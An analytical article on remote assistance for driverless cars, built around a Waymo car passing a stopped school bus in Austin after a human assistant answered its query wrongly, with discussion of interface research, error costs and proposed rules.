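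The requests also change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's requests concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent now. These are shares rather than counts, but they suggest that assistants get less routine practice with such obstacles and spend more of their time on other problems.

Remote assistants do some of their work after something has gone wrong. NTSB (2026) reports that when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo says its collision alerts should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but its assistants have no role in avoiding collisions in real time.

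### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider, so Texas law required traffic both ways to stop. The morning was clear and dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which draws on video of the incident.

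Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by in the lane next to the Waymo. An assistant in Novi answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including the Waymo, and none crashed.

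The NTSB has established that the assistant gave a wrong answer and that the car then moved, but not why either happened. It has not said which images the assistant saw, how large they were, or how long the assistant looked before answering. It has also not determined the probable cause, so School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes beyond the investigators' findings.

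### Possible explanations for the wrong answer

The wording may have contributed, because the prompt asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. An assistant who recognised the bus but missed the lights would answer "No", as would one who mistook it for a city bus. "Signals" is also vague, so an assistant might look for flashing lights and ignore the stop arms. Asking about the bus, the lights and the arms separately would take longer, but it would show which one the assistant got wrong.

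The picture is another possible cause. A strobe lit for a tenth of each second would appear dark in nine out of ten still images. Video would make the flashing easier to see if the frame rate was high enough. The stop arms don't flicker, but the three vehicles in the lane beside the bus drove between it and the Waymo, and each could have briefly hidden the arms. It is unknown whether they passed while the assistant was looking.

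The assistant may have felt rushed, because Waymo scores its assistants on handling time as well as correctness. But Waymo also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, which is a reason to take care, and neither policy shows that this assistant hurried.

Expectations could also have contributed to the mistake. Four other vehicles had passed the bus by the time the assistant answered, and anyone who saw them might have assumed that its signals were off. Assistants would also learn to expect "No" if most buses they are asked about have their signals off. They might then miss more of the buses with signals on, as people do with other rare targets. Waymo has not published how often the correct answer to this prompt is "Yes".

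Assistants should need very little evidence before answering "Yes", because the two possible errors have such different costs. Let F be the cost of making a car wait needlessly, M the cost of sending it past an active bus, and p the probability that the signals are on. "Yes" is the better answer whenever:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as a needless wait, an assistant should answer "Yes" whenever the chance that the signals are on exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent. Even an assistant who is 95 percent sure that the signals are off should therefore answer "Yes". If Waymo's correctness score counts both errors equally, it would give assistants no reason to be this cautious.

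The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or received an outdated picture, but neither seems likely to explain much. The assistant was in Michigan, while Waymo's foreign-licensed assistants work in the Philippines. The assistant also only had to say what was visible, not what Texas law required. At Waymo's usual latency, the picture would have been only a fraction of a second old, and the stop arms were out before the request and still out when the car passed. A much longer delay or a frozen picture remains possible.

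### Why the car accepted the answer

Companies say their cars reject unsafe advice, but this protection works better for some kinds of advice than others. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can show that the path is blocked. In Austin, the car had requested help with a fact, and the assistant supplied it. If the car accepted the answer, driving on would have appeared legal, and its path may have been clear.

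*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes both the human and the driving software as sensing, planning and acting. In those terms, the assistant's "No" was a sensing error, and the software could have broken the law even if it planned sensibly from that answer.

One possible safeguard is a second opinion. The car had already stopped, so it could have sent the question to another assistant before moving again. If each assistant wrongly answered "No" once in 100 times and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. Real errors would coincide more often, because a picture that misleads one person may mislead the next. Showing the second assistant a different camera view or a few seconds of replay would help.

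### The other school-bus passings

Investigators have not traced most of the illegal school bus passings in Austin to a remote assistant's answer. The school district had counted 24 passings by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Many of the earlier ones have a documented software explanation that doesn't involve assistants.

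Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because their software classified them as blocking it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, links 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to this behaviour. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

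Waymo had received at least four more violations for passing school buses by late January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB is also investigating a passing on 25 March. The assistant's error in January could explain one passing after the fix, but it doesn't show that assistants caused the others.

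On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents came after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the January counts from Austin, unless NHTSA includes many later incidents or incidents elsewhere. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The NTSB's investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so its findings may not appear until early 2027.

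After the NTSB's preliminary report, Waymo said it would cooperate with the investigation. School Bus Fleet reports that the company was also working with the school district to test stop-arm lighting patterns. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, had earlier told CBS News that none of the incidents involved a collision and that Waymo performs better around school buses than human drivers do. Human drivers account for most of Austin's violations, which Peña put at more than 10,000 a year before a recent reduction. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison needs to account for how often each group meets a stopped bus. Waymo says only that its cars meet thousands a week nationwide.

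### What assistants need on screen

In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine people with at least a year of teleoperation experience to rate 57 pieces of information that a screen could show permanently. Four rated them for remote assistance and five for remote driving, using 0 for irrelevant, 1 for nice to have and 2 for necessary. The table gives some average ratings for the period when the operator is helping the car.

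| Information on screen (Wolf and Diermeyer) | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The car's predicted path | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Predicted collision | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| Outside sound, on or off | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Latency | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Highlighted traffic signs | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Cabin sound, on or off | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Highlighted road users | 0.75 | 1.20 |
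| The software's confidence | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Most differences between the columns are small. If one of the four assistance experts had changed a rating by one point, the average would have moved by 0.25. The larger gap for cabin sound is more convincing, although three experts thought a system could avoid the need for sound controls by forwarding only relevant conversations.

The ratings also show what experienced people think operators need, which may differ from what helps them notice things. Highlighting road users scored low for assistance, but around a school bus those road users include children. Highlighting could also mislead assistants. If the software can't determine whether a bus's signals are active, it may leave them unmarked, and an assistant could conclude from the missing outline that they are off. Marking them as "uncertain" would avoid this.

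Wolf and Diermeyer then built a mock-up from photographs of a street and tested it online with 36 people, who guided a car by clicking points on the road. One version of the display always showed every element, while the other showed fewer when the car drove itself and added the rest when the car needed help. People took an average of 76.7 seconds to finish with the full display and 64.8 seconds with the changing one. The full display scored 68.5 out of 100 for usability, and the changing one scored 76.6.

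These results are weaker evidence for the changing display than they look, because everyone used the full display first and then repeated the same scenario with the changing one. Practice could explain the whole gain in speed. Clicks in the wrong place rose from 10 to 14. The street had no traffic lights or moving road users, so the test couldn't show whether either version helped people notice a hazard. Hiding unneeded information until the car requests help is still sensible, because it leaves less on the screen to search.

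### How quickly can someone understand the scene?

A remote assistant who connects to a car mid-trip hasn't seen what led up to the request. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including transmission. That average includes simple cabin checks as well as requests about difficult streets, so it doesn't show how long an assistant takes to understand a junction.

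Suppose an assistant answers in five seconds and spends one of them reading the question. At two fixations a second, the rate in the simulation of pilots' eye movements, the assistant has time to look at about eight places. A few fixations would go to the bus, its lights and its stop arms, and the rest would have to cover the pavement, the passing traffic and any second camera view. Eight fixations are enough if the assistant knows where to look, but too few to search the whole scene carefully.

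The freeze test would suit this job well because Waymo already trains assistants with playback of real recorded events. Stopping the recordings after two, five or ten seconds would show how much accuracy improves with viewing time. Using recordings of both active and inactive buses would also make it possible to measure assistants' ability to tell them apart separately from their tendency to answer "Yes".

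Companies mostly describe workload in terms of activity and time. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are, and Motional measures how long they take to connect and resolve a request. These measures can reveal a queue, but they don't distinguish 30 seconds spent on an easy question from 30 seconds spent on a frightening one. Waymo says a wellness programme assesses "cognitive overload" but doesn't explain how. When assistants handle hundreds of short requests, a one-question workload rating after a random sample of requests would be more informative than the NASA-TLX at the end of a shift.

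Remote assistants may also receive requests from several cars at once. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide automated vehicles at road works in three ways, with up to four requests waiting at the same time. A study of noticing could also usefully test whether people miss more in the first scene when they know that other requests are waiting.

### What rules could change

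No federal standards govern remote assistance in the United States, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, though Zoox says its training meets California's rules. In 2025, Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against the AVSC's voluntary guidance. German law sets educational criteria for remote operators, but meeting them is little indication of whether someone will notice a stop arm. Wolf and Diermeyer note that participants in an earlier study met the criteria with a university or state-certified technical degree.

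The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for legislation on remote assistants' location, latency, qualifications and reporting. Of these four, location has the weakest link to what assistants notice. Staff abroad may know less about American roads, but Waymo trains them in local rules, and the Austin assistant was in the United States. A latency limit matters more when Tesla's staff drive a car remotely as a last resort than when an assistant answers a question about a parked bus. The senator's office acknowledges that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

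Qualifications would help more if they tested perception directly. Waymo screens applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and assistants must pass a certification test for each type of request and recertify every six months. A rule could require those tests to include rare and partly hidden hazards, and could set a maximum miss rate.

Random checks of completed work are unlikely to catch rare mistakes. If assistants answered 10,000 bus questions in a month and got ten wrong, reviewers who checked a random 2 percent would have only an 18 percent chance of seeing any of the errors. Reviewing every "No" to a question about a possible school bus would be a much better use of their time.

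Reporting rules have a similar gap. Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes, but the Austin car didn't crash. The school district reported the violations, using bus cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arms. Most streets have no such monitoring. A rule that also covered wrong answers would start to show how often assistants give them, especially if companies had to report the question, the images and the time taken to answer.
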